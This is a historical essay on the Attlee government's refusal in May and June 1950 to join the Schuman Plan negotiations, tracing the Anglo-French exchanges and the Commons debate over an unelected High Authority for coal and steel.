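# Britain's refusal to join the Schuman Plan over supranational authority

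## What did the Schuman Plan propose, and what did Britain have at stake?

The Schuman Plan was a French proposal of 9 May 1950 to place French and German coal and steel production under one common authority, open to other European countries. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan, which Jean Monnet, the head of France's economic planning commissariat, had worked out in secret. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Six) accepted it and signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952, creating the European Coal and Steel Community, the first forerunner of today's European Union.

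Britain was Western Europe's largest producer of both coal and steel. In June 1950, Clement Attlee's Labour government declined to join the talks because France wanted every government to accept pooling and a binding authority as aims before discussing the details. Britain settled for an association agreement with the Community in 1954 and did not become a member until 1973.

### The declaration of 9 May 1950

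Schuman (1950), in *Declaration by Robert Schuman*, argued that a united Europe could not be built at one stroke or from a single plan, and that any first step had to deal with the old enmity between France and Germany. He chose coal and steel because guns and tanks were made of steel, and steelworks ran on coal. The coal and steel regions had long made munitions and had suffered more than any others from their use. Once the two countries produced their coal and steel in common, he wrote, war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

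A new body, the High Authority, would run the common industry. Schuman gave it four tasks: to modernise production and improve its quality, to supply coal and steel on identical terms in all member countries, to develop joint exports, and to equalise and improve workers' living conditions. For the transition he suggested a production and investment plan, a mechanism to even out prices, and a fund to help firms reorganise. Customs duties on coal and steel moving between members would end at once. Schuman said that, unlike an international cartel, in which producers divide up markets and keep profits high, the new organisation would merge the markets and expand output.

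Governments would appoint independent people to the High Authority, with equal representation, and would agree on a chairman. The Authority's decisions would be enforceable in every member country. Schuman promised some means of appeal but did not describe it, and he wanted a United Nations representative to report publicly on the Authority's work twice a year. He did not say how the members would vote, how long they would serve or whether anyone could dismiss them. The Six settled such matters in the treaty, which each parliament had to ratify.

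Schuman twice called the pooling of coal and steel a first step in the federation of Europe. British politicians disagreed about how far a government would commit itself to that aim by joining the talks. Anthony Eden, who opened the Commons debate on the plan for the Conservative opposition on 26 June, said that France had never made acceptance of federation a condition of the negotiation, according to Hansard, the official parliamentary record. Sir Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that the French approach committed the partners on Europe's political future as well as on coal and steel.

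The Cabinet Office's *Internal note from the British authorities on the economic implications* (1950), a Treasury paper that went to ministers on 11 May, traced the proposal to older French policy on the Ruhr, the coal and steel district at the centre of German heavy industry. France had at one time hoped to detach the Ruhr from Germany, then pressed for international ownership, and in 1948 reluctantly accepted a much weaker International Authority for the Ruhr. It had also given way on repeated increases in the steel output that the occupying powers allowed Germany. The Treasury thought that French worries had lately become commercial, centring on German competition, cheap coal for German steelmakers, and the growth of steelmaking around Ruhr coal instead of Lorraine's iron ore in eastern France.

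E. F. Schumacher, economic adviser to the National Coal Board, the public corporation that ran Britain's mines, put more weight on security. In *Note from the National Coal Board on the Schuman Plan*, Schumacher (1950) wrote that France could no longer hold German industry down as a victor, so it had offered Germany equal control over French coal and steel in return for some lasting control over German industry. He thought the French had judged this correctly. The two readings are compatible, and on either one the plan was primarily an arrangement between France and Germany, which Britain had to consider joining at short notice.

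### Supranational and intergovernmental control

The quarrel that followed was over the difference between supranational and intergovernmental bodies. A supranational body can make decisions that bind a member state without that state's consent to each one, while in an intergovernmental body each government keeps the right to refuse a decision.

Suppose, for example, that a colliery in the north of England is losing money and that a mine in the Ruhr could supply its customers more cheaply. Britain already belonged to an intergovernmental body that might have discussed such a case, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). Sixteen European governments and the authorities of the western zones of Germany had founded it to carry out the recovery programme under American Marshall aid. Article 14 of its founding treaty, the *Convention for European Economic Co-operation* (1948),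 in the United Nations Treaty Series, normally required all members to agree to a decision. A member could abstain by declaring that it had no interest in the subject, and the others could then make a decision that bound only themselves. If the OEEC took up the colliery, the British minister would instruct his delegate to say no, and the pit would stay open. The Coal Board or the government in London might still close it later, but the miners could then hold the government responsible at the next election.

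If the High Authority had power over closures, a few independent members, taking no instructions from London, would compare costs across all the coalfields and might decide that an English pit should close. The British government could appeal against the decision but could not refuse it. If the miners then voted out their government, the members who had closed their pit would remain in office.

Cripps gave nearly the same example in the Commons. He said Britain was already shutting uneconomic pits and opening others, and asked whether it should leave that work to a body that could put a whole coalfield out of production without bearing any social or political responsibility. His example went further than Schuman's text, which did not mention closing mines. The text proposed a production and investment plan, and conditions that would in time shift output to wherever productivity was highest.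 It was plausible to infer a power to close pits from that. But Cripps himself spoke of the Authority's "direction or recommendation", and a mine manager would be bound only by a direction.

More generally, Schumacher doubted that any national government could manage its economy with a sector as large as coal and steel outside its jurisdiction. It would still be responsible for employment, wages, prices, the budget and the balance of payments, all of which depend heavily on coal and steel. He objected to giving up sovereignty one industry at a time, but not to giving it up as such, and thought that countries might well pool their general economic policies.

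He also noted that in an authority with two equal partners neither can outvote the other, so France and Germany could hand over sweeping powers on paper and lose very little. With Britain as a third partner of similar weight, each country would hold less than half the votes and any two could overrule the third. On this view, British entry would itself have turned a largely nominal surrender of power into a real one for all three countries. The argument assumes that members from the same country would vote together, and Schuman insisted on independent persons to prevent this.

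### Britain's coal, steel and trade

Cripps told the Commons that Britain produced about half of Western Europe's coal and about a third of its steel. *The Schuman Plan and Franco-British relations*, published by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre that documents European integration, puts Britain's share of the output of Europe's main producing countries at 37% in 1949, but does not specify whether that means coal, steel or both combined.

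Figures for individual countries support his claim about coal. British mines produced 215 million tons in 1949, according to the British Embassy in The Hague (*Note from the Press Service of the British Embassy*, 1950). The Six and the Saar, a German coal district then tied economically to France, together produced 209.4 million tonnes, according to CVCE's *La production d'acier et de charbon en Europe (1936-1958)* (2000). Britain's lead in steel was narrower. It made 15.8 million tonnes of crude steel in 1949, according to official figures in Hansard (1978). France made 9.1 million tons, and the occupying powers limited West Germany to 11.1 million tons a year, although its steelworks could have produced a good deal more.

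This weight made Britain valuable to the French. The British Embassy expected German industry to dominate French industry unless other members balanced it, and no other country could do that as well as Britain. For Britain the attraction was less obvious. Its steel was cheaper than French, Belgian and most German steel, and three quarters of its direct steel exports went outside Europe. Steel was also an essential material in 47% of all British exports. But Britain depended on Germany and France for some raw materials. Its steelworks used scrap from Germany, and about a tenth of the iron ore they smelted came from French North Africa.

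On 11 May the Treasury saw risks for Britain in both joining and staying out. It expected a Franco-German authority to make almost no difference to Britain in the short term. Later, a combined Franco-German industry could attack Britain's export markets and perhaps its home market. If Sweden joined as well, Britain might lose some of its rich Swedish ore and have to join later on poor terms. But if Britain joined and the Authority sent production to the cheapest sites, steelmaking might gather in the area of the Ruhr, the Saar and Luxembourg, and the British industry would shrink. Three weeks later the Committee of Officials (1950), a group of senior civil servants, advised ministers that the economic arguments were not conclusive either way, even though, by Cripps's account, almost the whole British economy depended on coal and steel. The decision therefore rested mostly on political questions.

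### The Ruhr, the Commonwealth and a small majority

Britain was the occupying power in the Ruhr and already had some control over German heavy industry. With France and the United States, it had set up the Ruhr Authority, which divided German coal, coke and steel between export and the home market. The three powers also ran joint groups that supervised the German coal and steel industries. Britain therefore had a say over German production, while no foreign body had authority over its own mines and steelworks. Schuman left these arrangements in place for the time being, and the High Authority was to take account of the Ruhr Authority's powers and of Germany's obligations for as long as they lasted. Few people expected them to last long. Schumacher described the occupation controls as a passing phase and thought that the Ruhr Authority no longer had any clear function, so Britain's influence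 over German industry was losing value whether or not it joined the plan.

The Commonwealth, which linked Britain with its dominions and several former colonies, mattered to Britain as a market and as a basis for its standing in the world. Commonwealth countries bought much of Britain's exported steel, and they and Britain gave each other's goods tariff preferences. Cripps feared that supranational control would endanger these preferences. He also believed that Britain could not join a political federation limited to Western Europe and still keep its Commonwealth ties, its Atlantic obligations and its standing as a world power. The Committee of Officials called it settled policy that Britain should not commit itself irrevocably to Europe unless it could measure the extent and effects of the commitment. Eden did not believe the Commonwealth was an obstacle, and he quoted the Australian prime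 minister, Robert Menzies, who had said he was friendly to the basic idea of European union.

Labour had won by a landslide in 1945, but the election of February 1950 left it with an overall majority of five seats and little room for error. The coal industry was especially sensitive. Deschamps (1997), in *Reactions in the United Kingdom*, writes that the government had nationalised the mines to secure full employment and feared that foreign competition would force unprofitable pits to close. It also feared that a Europe led by industrialists would threaten the new welfare state.

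### Who owned the mines and the steelworks

Britain's coal and steel industries were at different stages of nationalisation in the spring of 1950, a difference that accounts of the British refusal often overlook. Parliament passed the Coal Industry Nationalisation Act in 1946, and the National Coal Board took over the mines on 1 January 1947, so the state had owned them for more than three years when Schuman announced his plan.

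British steel was still privately owned when Britain announced its refusal on 3 June 1950, although the government planned how the country's steel was allocated and had the law it needed to take the companies over. The Iron and Steel Act had received royal assent on 24 November 1949, but a new public body, the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain, did not acquire the companies' shares until 15 February 1951. The firms then carried on under their own boards, whereas the state had taken over the coal businesses directly. Ministers therefore had an existing public industry to protect in coal, but in steel they had only a programme of nationalisation, which the Conservatives opposed and reversed by an Act of 1953.

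Schuman tried to keep ownership out of the plan, writing that the creation of the High Authority would "in no way prejudge the methods of ownership of enterprises". A member could nationalise its steelworks, sell them or leave them as they were. France itself had nationalised its coal mines, as Schumacher pointed out, and saw no obstacle there to pooling them. But the High Authority was to share the power to decide how much coal a mine produced, whoever owned it. A government that had nationalised its mines to plan their output could therefore keep them and still lose part of its reason for owning them. The Treasury's paper of 11 May listed the position of nationalised industries among the plan's constitutional difficulties, and based its economic forecasts on the assumption that these difficulties would be overcome.

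## How did Britain come to say no between 9 May and 3 June 1950?

### Secrecy and the first British reactions

On the afternoon of 9 May the French ambassador in London, René Massigli, told Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, that France would announce a plan for pooling coal and steel later that day. Attlee gave this account to the Commons on 13 June, according to Hansard's *Schuman Plan (Anglo-French discussions)* (1950). Monnet and Schuman had expected British reservations and had not approached the British while preparing the plan. They had kept it so secret, according to CVCE, that even Massigli had not known of it.

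Others heard about the plan before Bevin did. *Un changement d'espérance* (Rieben, Nathusius and colleagues, 2000), a collection of documents on the declaration, contains nine drafts dated from 17 April to 6 May. It also contains a letter that Schuman sent to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, on 7 May, and Adenauer's replies of 8 May. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, was in Paris the day before the announcement, and according to CVCE he too had approved the plan before Bevin knew of it.

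Bevin complained to Schuman and Acheson on 11 May in London, where the three were meeting to discuss the occupation of Germany. According to the *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950), he said that the Commons had naturally assumed he knew all about the plan, which put him in an embarrassing position. He had thought the three occupying powers would consult one another about Germany, and he asked whether the French meant to set a precedent. Acheson, who was less troubled, said he had not been a party to the announcement and recalled that the devaluation of sterling had caused other governments similar embarrassment.

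Schuman expressed his personal regret and explained that he had feared leaks and had wanted to produce a psychological shock. He denied presenting anyone with a fait accompli, saying that the plan was only a proposal that needed technical study and discussion by the governments concerned. He also said that France had not negotiated with anybody, which was technically true, but he did not mention his exchange of letters with Adenauer. Bevin then asked whether the Allied High Commission, through which the three powers supervised West Germany, would handle the German side of any talks. Schuman said that it certainly would.

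On the same day Attlee welcomed the plan in the Commons as a contribution to Franco-German relations and a way to resolve some of Western Europe's economic problems. But leading ministers had privately criticised the French initiative at a Foreign Office meeting on 10 May, and on 19 May the diplomat Sir Roger Makins advised Bevin to wait and see, according to CVCE's *The British position on the Schuman proposal*. Resentment at the secrecy does not seem to have decided the matter. Two weeks after his complaint, Bevin asked to join the talks from the start, and in June Attlee told the Commons that the enthusiastic German response had justified the French method.

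### Monnet and Schuman in London

Monnet came to London in mid-May with two of his staff, Étienne Hirsch and Pierre Uri. His main contact was Sir Edwin Plowden, chairman of the Economic Planning Board. Plowden asked how France would set up the High Authority, how the Authority would intervene, and what would protect members against arbitrary decisions. He also asked whether the Authority alone could close firms, and how it would secure full employment.

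Monnet wrote in his memoirs, quoted at length by Rieben and colleagues, that the British did not want to commit themselves to principles, or even to a method of negotiating, without knowing all the practical consequences in advance. He saw working out those consequences as the purpose of the negotiation. He thought that only a written document would reassure the government, so he promised to send Plowden a letter. Plowden later told Mayne (1982), in *Interview with Lord Plowden*, that he thought the Schuman Plan was really a political plan to get European countries to surrender sovereignty in one field, and that this had no appeal for the British, who wanted something practical.

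Before Monnet left, Cripps asked him whether France would go ahead with Germany and without Britain. Monnet said he hoped with all his heart that Britain would join from the start, but that France would go ahead in any case. He said the British were realists and would adjust to the facts once they saw that the plan had succeeded. Plowden remembered him saying much the same in April 1949, that the English would not join a theoretical organisation and would want to come in only once they saw it working. Monnet could therefore regard a British refusal as temporary, which probably made it easier for him to hold firm.

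The lack of detail was deliberate. On 23 May Monnet explained the procedure to the Allied High Commission in Germany. Governments would first accept the principles of the declaration and then send negotiators to draw up a treaty. The treaty could be very simple and would mainly define the High Authority's tasks and powers. Once the parliaments had approved it, technicians would work out how to implement it. Monnet did not want experts at the table from the start because he expected their objections to paralyse the talks. Monnet's account gave British ministers good reason for their later fear that France would ask them to sign a treaty before anyone had examined how the scheme would work.

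At the same meeting the acting British commissioner asked whether West Germany could negotiate as a sovereign government, with no Allied observer present, while the occupying powers still controlled its coal and steel. His American colleague, John McCloy, thought Germany's freedom of decision should appear complete. The British commissioner agreed, but called this a considerable innovation. The High Commission still expected to see the draft treaty, but it would have no seat at the talks, a much smaller role than Bevin had understood from Schuman on 11 May.

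That afternoon Adenauer accepted the draft joint communiqué that Monnet had brought to Bonn. France gave the text to Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Italy on 24 May and to Britain the next day. Attlee told the Commons in June that the German acceptance had naturally determined the course of the exchanges that followed. Once Germany had agreed to the text, any change France made to please London would reopen it.

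### The notes of 25 to 31 May

In its memorandum of 25 May, the French Government (1950) invited Britain to negotiate on the same conditions as Germany. Under the draft communiqué, the governments would declare themselves resolved to pool production and set up the High Authority. They would negotiate on the basis of the "principles and essential undertakings" in Schuman's declaration and draw up a treaty for their parliaments to ratify.

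On the same day Monnet sent Plowden the promised letter, which described the High Authority's role and powers at length. He later wrote that the exercise had helped him and his staff define some of their ideas more exactly, especially on parliamentary control of the Authority. But he soon concluded that such explanations would not overcome the basic disagreement, which was about the order of proceeding.

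In *Message from Ernest Bevin to Robert Schuman*, which crossed with the French memorandum, Bevin (1950) proposed that France and Germany begin direct talks as soon as possible. Britain would take part from the outset, in the hope that it could join the scheme once the details were clearer. He thought a full international conference unsuitable at that stage because no country could attend one without long preparation and some commitment.

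The British ambassador in Paris, Sir Oliver Harvey, delivered this message on the evening of 25 May, after the French invitations had gone out. The next day Hervé Alphand, who dealt with economic affairs at the French Foreign Ministry, telegraphed to French embassies that it was impossible to go back on the earlier proposals. He also did not want any government to attend only as an observer, because this would make agreement harder. He pointed out that a government that accepted the French basis for negotiation would not be bound to sign the treaty, and that countries could join later.

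The British Embassy in Paris (1950) then delivered Britain's reply to the French memorandum. The French called this reply the note of 27 May. In it, Britain said it could not subscribe to the communiqué or accept its principles in advance. If France insisted on the prior commitment, Britain would reluctantly have to stay out of the talks. The British accepted that the talks could no longer be purely Franco-German if other governments were willing to join on the German terms, and that France might have to consult those governments before admitting anyone on different terms. They suggested that France might issue a single communiqué setting out each government's attitude.

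A French Foreign Ministry spokesman told journalists that France was not asking anyone to bind themselves in advance to an agreement, according to *Steel and Coal Merger* (1950), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. But governments that joined the talks had to accept the principle of the High Authority beforehand. The French saw a difference, since a government could accept the principle, negotiate and still reject the treaty. The British thought that accepting the principle was itself a commitment, which they could not honestly make without knowing what it involved.

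On 30 May the French Government (1950) tried to clear up what it called a misunderstanding. It confirmed that no country would be committed until it had signed a treaty and its parliament had ratified it. France wanted agreement on the fundamental objectives only so that the negotiators would have common principles to help them resolve the practical difficulties. It also addressed some of Plowden's points. The High Authority would act within a limited mandate, and the treaty would define precisely its powers and the means of appeal that Schuman had promised. The Authority would promote general expansion and would not undo the results of full employment policies, but it had to be independent of governments and private interests. The French objected to the "special position" that Britain wanted in the talks and asked it to join on the same basis as the other countries.

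The promise of precise powers went further than the very simple treaty Monnet had described a week earlier, but it seems to have made little impression in London. Three days later, British ministers still understood that France wanted a treaty on general principles to be concluded and ratified before anyone examined a practical scheme in detail.

Britain made its last attempt at a formula on 31 May. According to the British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet on the refusal to participate* (1950), it offered to join the talks if France added a final paragraph to the communiqué. The paragraph would say that the British government would take part in a constructive spirit, hoping for a scheme it could join, but could not yet make a more precise commitment.

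### Why Monnet refused special terms

The extra paragraph would have brought Britain into the talks as the only country that had not accepted a binding High Authority as an aim. Monnet immediately advised the French government against it. According to CVCE, he thought that a special status for Britain would directly threaten the plan's supranational character, and that the negotiations had no chance unless the participants showed from the outset that they agreed on the aims. Alphand had similarly written in his telegram of 26 May that the talks must not open a discussion of the principles themselves. Britain, a large producer that had not accepted those principles, would have been free to open that discussion, and other hesitant governments might have asked for the same freedom.

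During the London talks, Schuman told a press conference that a country that could not participate fully might have some form of association compatible with British economic structures and ideas. Monnet thought this imprudent. In his experience, it was a mistake to give the British special conditions, or even to let them hope for any, but they would sooner or later become full partners if others firmly offered them cooperation as equals. Plowden admired Monnet greatly, but told Mayne that he had always wondered whether Britain would have joined such a community much earlier if Monnet had been a little more flexible about the surrender of sovereignty.

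### The French draft and the deadline

France rejected the extra paragraph and on 1 June offered a new draft of the communiqué. The governments would now "set to themselves as an immediate aim" what they had been "resolved" to do in the first draft. The French also removed the reference to essential undertakings because the French word for undertakings, *engagements*, had caused misunderstanding in London.

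Alphand told the French embassies that the new text did not alter the French position at all, and he instructed the mission in Bonn to stress this to Adenauer's adviser Herbert Blankenhorn. The Committee of Officials in London also found the text basically the same as the earlier proposal.

Harvey received the French note in Paris on the night of 1 June and sent it to London at once. Reuter's diplomatic correspondent reported in *Negotiations as to Europe's Steel and Coal; Crisis Caused* that it led to a series of late-night conferences there. Britain had until 8 p.m. on 2 June to accept. Otherwise France would open negotiations with the countries that had agreed to its terms, while keeping Britain informed so that it could join when it felt able. Alphand hoped to publish the communiqué during 2 June, which probably explains the choice of hour.

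Herbert Morrison, the Lord President of the Council, and Kenneth Younger, the Minister of State at the Foreign Office, visited Bevin that morning in the London hospital where he was waiting for an operation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Record of a conversation with Ernest Bevin on the Schuman Plan* (1950), they told him that the new formula would not legally commit Britain, but that the word "aim" represented the basic idea of the scheme, a European organisation through which German industry could be controlled. They said that if the government did not accept this idea, it should say so without delay. By 2 June, therefore, the dispute was mainly about whether Britain could publicly adopt an aim whose consequences it had not been able to examine, rather than whether the formula was legally binding.

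Bevin thought that the government could not commit itself even to the principle of pooling until the Cabinet had had a chance to consider the plan. In his view, the process should have begun with a commission to advise governments on whether such a scheme was desirable. He also called the French demand an ultimatum and feared that giving in to it would invite more. Yet he said that Britain must do everything in its power to make the plan succeed. He proposed that the ministers of the interested countries meet to settle the procedure, and that governments draw up a treaty only when they could see the full implications of the scheme. If France refused, he thought it should go ahead without Britain.

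### The Cabinet meeting of 2 June

The Cabinet met at 10 Downing Street at 2.30 p.m., five and a half hours before the deadline, with Morrison in the chair. The attendance list has eight Cabinet ministers, including those responsible for defence, labour and Commonwealth relations. Prime Minister Attlee, Foreign Secretary Bevin and Chancellor Cripps were absent, although Morrison reported what Bevin had told him that morning. Younger and Plowden were also present, as was Sir Edward Bridges of the Treasury, who had signed the officials' report.

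Younger summarised the exchanges with Paris and then the recommendations of the officials, who had met that morning. Ministers had the recommendations before them in a Cabinet paper, C.P. (50) 120. The officials did not rule out some pooling or some surrender of sovereignty, but thought it wrong to pledge either without knowing more precisely what France was asking Britain to accept. They wrote that the difference between the two governments was real, that clever drafting could not hide it, and that it was therefore better to face it now than later. They recommended that Britain reject the French proposal and immediately explain its attitude in public.

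The Committee of Officials also considered the consequences of a refusal. They regarded the new approach to Franco-German relations as the most important aspect of the plan and very much in Britain's interest, and they warned ministers to consider how British abstention might affect it. But they saw no economic cause for alarm if the French went ahead, and they thought it unlikely that refusing the French terms now would prevent Britain from joining European discussions in some manner later. This judgment and France's offer to keep Britain informed made the refusal look like a decision that Britain could revisit. The officials gave less thought to how much the other countries might settle in the meantime.

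Morrison then reported that Bevin also wanted to reject the French draft and to propose a meeting of ministers. The Cabinet generally agreed. Ministers thought it unreasonable to expect any British government to accept the principle without a chance to assess the consequences for key industries, exports and employment.

The Cabinet Secretary, Sir Norman Brook, recorded six further points from the discussion, two of them about public reaction. Ministers expected most people in Britain to support them, apart from groups that favoured almost any scheme for European integration. They were less confident about the United States, where their refusal might look like further reluctance over European union. This was one reason to publish an explanation quickly.

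Ministers also resented being given 24 hours to answer a French ultimatum, and wanted to try again to dissuade France from going ahead on this basis. Someone suggested arguing that West Germany could not join the talks without the permission of all the occupying powers. Others replied that Britain could hardly use this argument now, because on 11 May Attlee had welcomed Franco-German discussion of the plan. It might still be useful later, since Germany would need the occupiers' agreement before it handed control of its basic industries to an international authority.

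Some ministers suspected that France had a political motive for its haste. They suggested that it might see the plan as a way to avoid the additional defence commitments that the North Atlantic Council had recently signalled, or that it might know Washington would support an early agreement. The minutes record no evidence for either suggestion.

The ministers also considered accepting the formula with reservations, as some other governments had done. They decided against it because they thought joining with mental reservations and withdrawing later would harm relations with France more than staying out. Another point raised was that Britain should be slow to accept the principle without consulting the Commonwealth, especially as the plan seemed to involve some surrender of sovereignty.

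The British Cabinet then took three decisions. Britain would not take part in examining the plan on the basis of the French draft. Younger would arrange for a message suggesting that France call a meeting of ministers in Paris to consider how best to examine the proposal. If France went ahead regardless, the government would publish an explanation without delay, and Morrison would settle the text with Younger. The Cabinet had already decided to drop a reference to the Atlantic Pact from the officials' draft of this statement, and wanted the text to express regret that French insistence on a prior commitment had kept Britain out.

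### The communiqués of 3 June

France turned down the ministers' meeting a few hours after receiving the proposal. The French Foreign Ministry thought the notes had already made both positions clear, and that a meeting would delay the negotiations with no serious prospect of bringing the two sides closer. Bevin's proposal did not address the French objection to an open discussion of principles, because it would have moved that discussion from an exchange of notes to a conference.

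On 3 June the Six published the text that Britain had refused, with their own names filled in. The French government wrote in a commentary, printed by Rieben and colleagues, that it had been unable to overcome Britain's hesitations. It promised to keep London constantly informed and to take the fullest account of British views, so that Britain could join or associate itself with the work when it thought this possible.

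In a communiqué published the same day, the British government said it would neither accept nor reject the plan's principles in advance. It considered a detailed discussion of the scheme and its political and economic consequences essential before any treaty. If it committed itself to principles without knowing how they would work, it might later have to withdraw, and its responsibility to Parliament and the people prevented it from negotiating on those terms.

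This matched what the Cabinet had decided. Ministers had refused to commit to the principle before they saw the details, but they had not decided whether Britain could ever place its coal and steel under a binding High Authority. Their remarks about sovereignty and the Commonwealth suggest that many of them would have been reluctant even if they had seen a full scheme. But officials had left the possibility open, and no one had yet asked ministers to choose. Because the French made accepting the principle a condition of entry, Britain stayed out by leaving the question undecided.

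Attlee kept to this position in the Commons on 13 June. He called the plan "a great idea" but said that Britain could not accept its details, or even its exact principle, before knowing how it would work in practice. According to Hansard, one Labour member asked who would employ the country's three-quarters of a million miners under the plan, and Attlee replied that he could not say because there were no details. He promised that Britain would keep studying the plan, but he ruled out an alternative British proposal for the time being because it might look like an attempt to divert the Six's talks, due to open in Paris on 20 June.

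## What was the objection to an unelected authority, and how strong was it?

The House of Commons debated the refusal on 26 and 27 June 1950, in the week after the Six opened their talks in Paris. Eden moved that Britain should join on the same condition as the Netherlands, which had accepted the French principles but kept the right to go back on them if they proved unworkable. Cripps moved an amendment that welcomed Schuman's initiative and approved the government's refusal to commit itself in advance. According to Hansard, the government defeated the motion by 309 votes to 289 and carried its amendment by 309 to 296, comfortable margins for a party with so small an overall majority. The Spectator (1950) reported that every Labour member except three who were ill had voted with the government and six Conservatives had abstained.

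### The government's argument

Attlee and Cripps rested most of their case on the nature of the High Authority. Neither set out the argument formally, but their speeches contain all of its steps:

1. Coal and steel largely decide a country's employment, its trade and its ability to defend itself.
2. People who control industries of this importance must answer to the voters for what they do.
3. The High Authority would control coal and steel, because its decisions would bind governments.
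4. Its members would be appointees who answered to no government and no electorate.
5. Britain should therefore not give the High Authority this control.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputed how much depended on coal and steel. Cripps added that the industries' location in Western Europe was of the highest strategic importance. The Conservatives agreed, and thought this was a reason for Britain to join the talks.

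In his closing speech on 27 June, Attlee called it ridiculous to stand for the absolute sovereignty of the individual state. He said the important question was which body received the power a state gave up. In the OEEC, the United Nations and the other cases Eden had cited, he argued, governments had surrendered some freedom to people responsible to parliaments. Under the Schuman Plan they would surrender it to "an irresponsible body appointed by no one and responsible to no one".

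Half of that description was wrong, because Schuman had proposed that governments appoint the members. Attlee himself spoke of "appointed persons" a moment later, and his real complaint was about what would happen after they were appointed. Cripps had put this more exactly the day before, according to Hansard, when he objected to a body of six or nine people that governments would set up but could not then influence.

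Attlee based his view of the Authority partly on a French working document that *The Times* had summarised that morning. He understood from it that the Authority would make binding decisions by majority vote, and that its members might have to answer to a gathering of legislators once a year. Churchill interrupted several times to ask whether this was French government policy or only the work of Monnet's experts, and pointed out that France was one of six governments at the table. Attlee replied that the document showed the principle Britain would have had to accept. He thought it made no sense to accept a principle and then add safeguards until nothing was left of it.

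The yearly meeting weakened Attlee's claim that the Authority was "utterly undemocratic", and he passed over it quickly. Maurice Edelman, a Labour backbencher, had given reasons earlier that day for thinking it worthless. According to Hansard, he doubted that a parliamentary assembly "scraped up" to review a whole year's work in a very short time would have the technical or political capacity to prevent an abuse of power. He also doubted that the Authority's members could be as independent as Schuman wanted. He said they would inevitably have personal, national and perhaps commercial ties, and would form an oligarchy with no elected body over them.

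### A coalfield without a responsible minister

Cripps made the argument most concretely when he asked who should decide to close a coalfield. Two weeks later John Strachey, the Secretary of State for War, quoted this passage, citing column 1942 of the official report, and Attlee's passage on "appointed persons", citing column 2166. The passages appear in columns 1940 and 2164 of the online edition of Hansard, which confirms that Cripps spoke the first.

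Cripps added that the prospect dangerously echoed what had happened to British shipbuilding between the wars. He was probably thinking of National Shipbuilders Security, a company that shipbuilders set up in 1930 to buy surplus yards and close them. It closed Palmer's yard at Jarrow, in the north-east of England, and left most of the town's workers without jobs. Labour members knew the case well. But British businessmen closed the yard, so the example shows that control without political responsibility was already familiar from British private industry.

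He also raised an objection that would have applied even to an elected coal and steel authority. If its decisions reduced Britain's sales of coal and steel outside Europe, Britain would struggle to pay for essential imports, which the Authority would know nothing about and have no powers over. The British government would have to deal with the consequences of a decision taken by people with a much narrower task. Schumacher had made the same objection in more general terms, and no parliamentary assembly for coal and steel alone could have removed it.

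### What the argument would justify

The objection to an unelected authority went further than the policy that ministers used it to defend. In its amendment, the government said only that Britain could not commit itself in advance to a High Authority. But if the people who control basic industries must answer to the voters, and the members of the High Authority would not, then Britain should have refused such an authority after the talks as well as before them. Attlee took both positions in one speech. He said that Labour would not accept the principle of handing over the country's most vital economic forces, but also that the French method might or might not turn out to be the right one.

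Cripps thought a supranational authority of independent persons could hardly work in democratic countries unless complete political federation came first, presumably because only a federal parliament could control it. He also ruled out British membership of a West European federation, so Britain could have joined almost no version of the High Authority except one without binding powers.

John Hynd, a Labour backbencher from Sheffield, also wanted democratic control over any such authority. But he said he would prefer that control to come from a federal government of Western Europe or a wider area, which would mean pooling more power and electing the people who held it.

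Some Conservatives shared the objection. Major Legge-Bourke, the member for the Isle of Ely, said that an authority able to bind governments could work only if all men were perfect and would otherwise tend towards tyranny. He did not vote on his own party's motion but voted against the government's amendment because it welcomed the French plan.

### The Colchester speech

Strachey took this argument to its conclusion at an open-air meeting in Colchester on 1 July. He gave the press a text beforehand, and Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, a Conservative front-bencher, read much of it to the Commons on 11 July, according to Hansard. It described a council of eight or nine "dictators" who could close half the mines of South Wales or the steel mills of Sheffield if they thought it would profit the shareholders. Strachey wrote that the plan's real purpose was to prevent popular control of Europe's basic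 industries. Nationalisation, he argued, had alarmed the great capitalist interests, and they had responded with this sort of plan. He compared it to a scheme for a European central bank by Montagu Norman, a former governor of the Bank of England, and went on to say that Labour had only to "expose this plot" to defeat it.

The speech caused a row because four days earlier the House had voted, at the government's request, to welcome Schuman's initiative. According to Hansard, when Conservatives asked on 5 July whether Strachey had stated government policy, Attlee replied that "plot" had referred to the opposition's manoeuvres in Parliament and that the reports had confused these with the Schuman Plan. Earl Winterton, a Conservative, accused Attlee of charging journalists of every political view with false reporting.

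On 11 July Strachey said that the text consisted only of notes, and that just before the disputed word he had added a remark about the Tories trying to bring down the government. The Press Association stood by its report. Its journalist at Colchester had recorded two small departures from the text, but not this remark. One departure was a comment that the people who drew up the plan had no doubt acted from excellent motives, which seemed inconsistent with what followed.

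The records cannot settle what Strachey said in that sentence, but this matters less than either side suggested, because the text attributed an anti-democratic purpose to the plan whatever "plot" referred to. Strachey now withdrew that claim, regretted his tone and said he should not have speculated about the planners' reasons. The Spectator of 14 July 1950 reported that Churchill, Maxwell Fyfe and the Liberal leader, Clement Davies, did not accept the explanation, and that Attlee had again shielded his colleague.

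But Strachey did not withdraw the objection. He said he could not accept handing the two industries to people who were not responsible to governments, though he admitted that this went beyond anything the government had yet had to decide. He thought Britain should enter the talks at once if France dropped its demand for a prior commitment. But if a British government then agreed to an authority of this kind, "a quite new situation would arise", which probably meant that he would resign. Attlee's narrower answer, on 5 July, was that Britain could not accept the principle before discussing it. The Colchester affair therefore revealed a difference within the government that the wording of its amendment had hidden.

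### Why nationalisation sharpened the point

Strachey told the Commons that the British people had only just achieved a measure of democratic control over coal and steel. In coal this was a real change. Before 1947, colliery companies decided whether to close pits, and a minister could truthfully tell miners that the decision was not his. After nationalisation, the Minister of Fuel and Power appointed the National Coal Board, and Parliament expected him to account for the industry.

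Nationalisation had made the British government answerable for coal, and the plan would have taken away some of its control over the industry. If Britain had joined and the High Authority had made a decision that forced a Durham pit to close, the miners would still have gone to the minister, because the state owned the pit. He would have had to defend a decision that he had not made and could not reverse. A minister in a country with private mines could more easily have stayed out of it.

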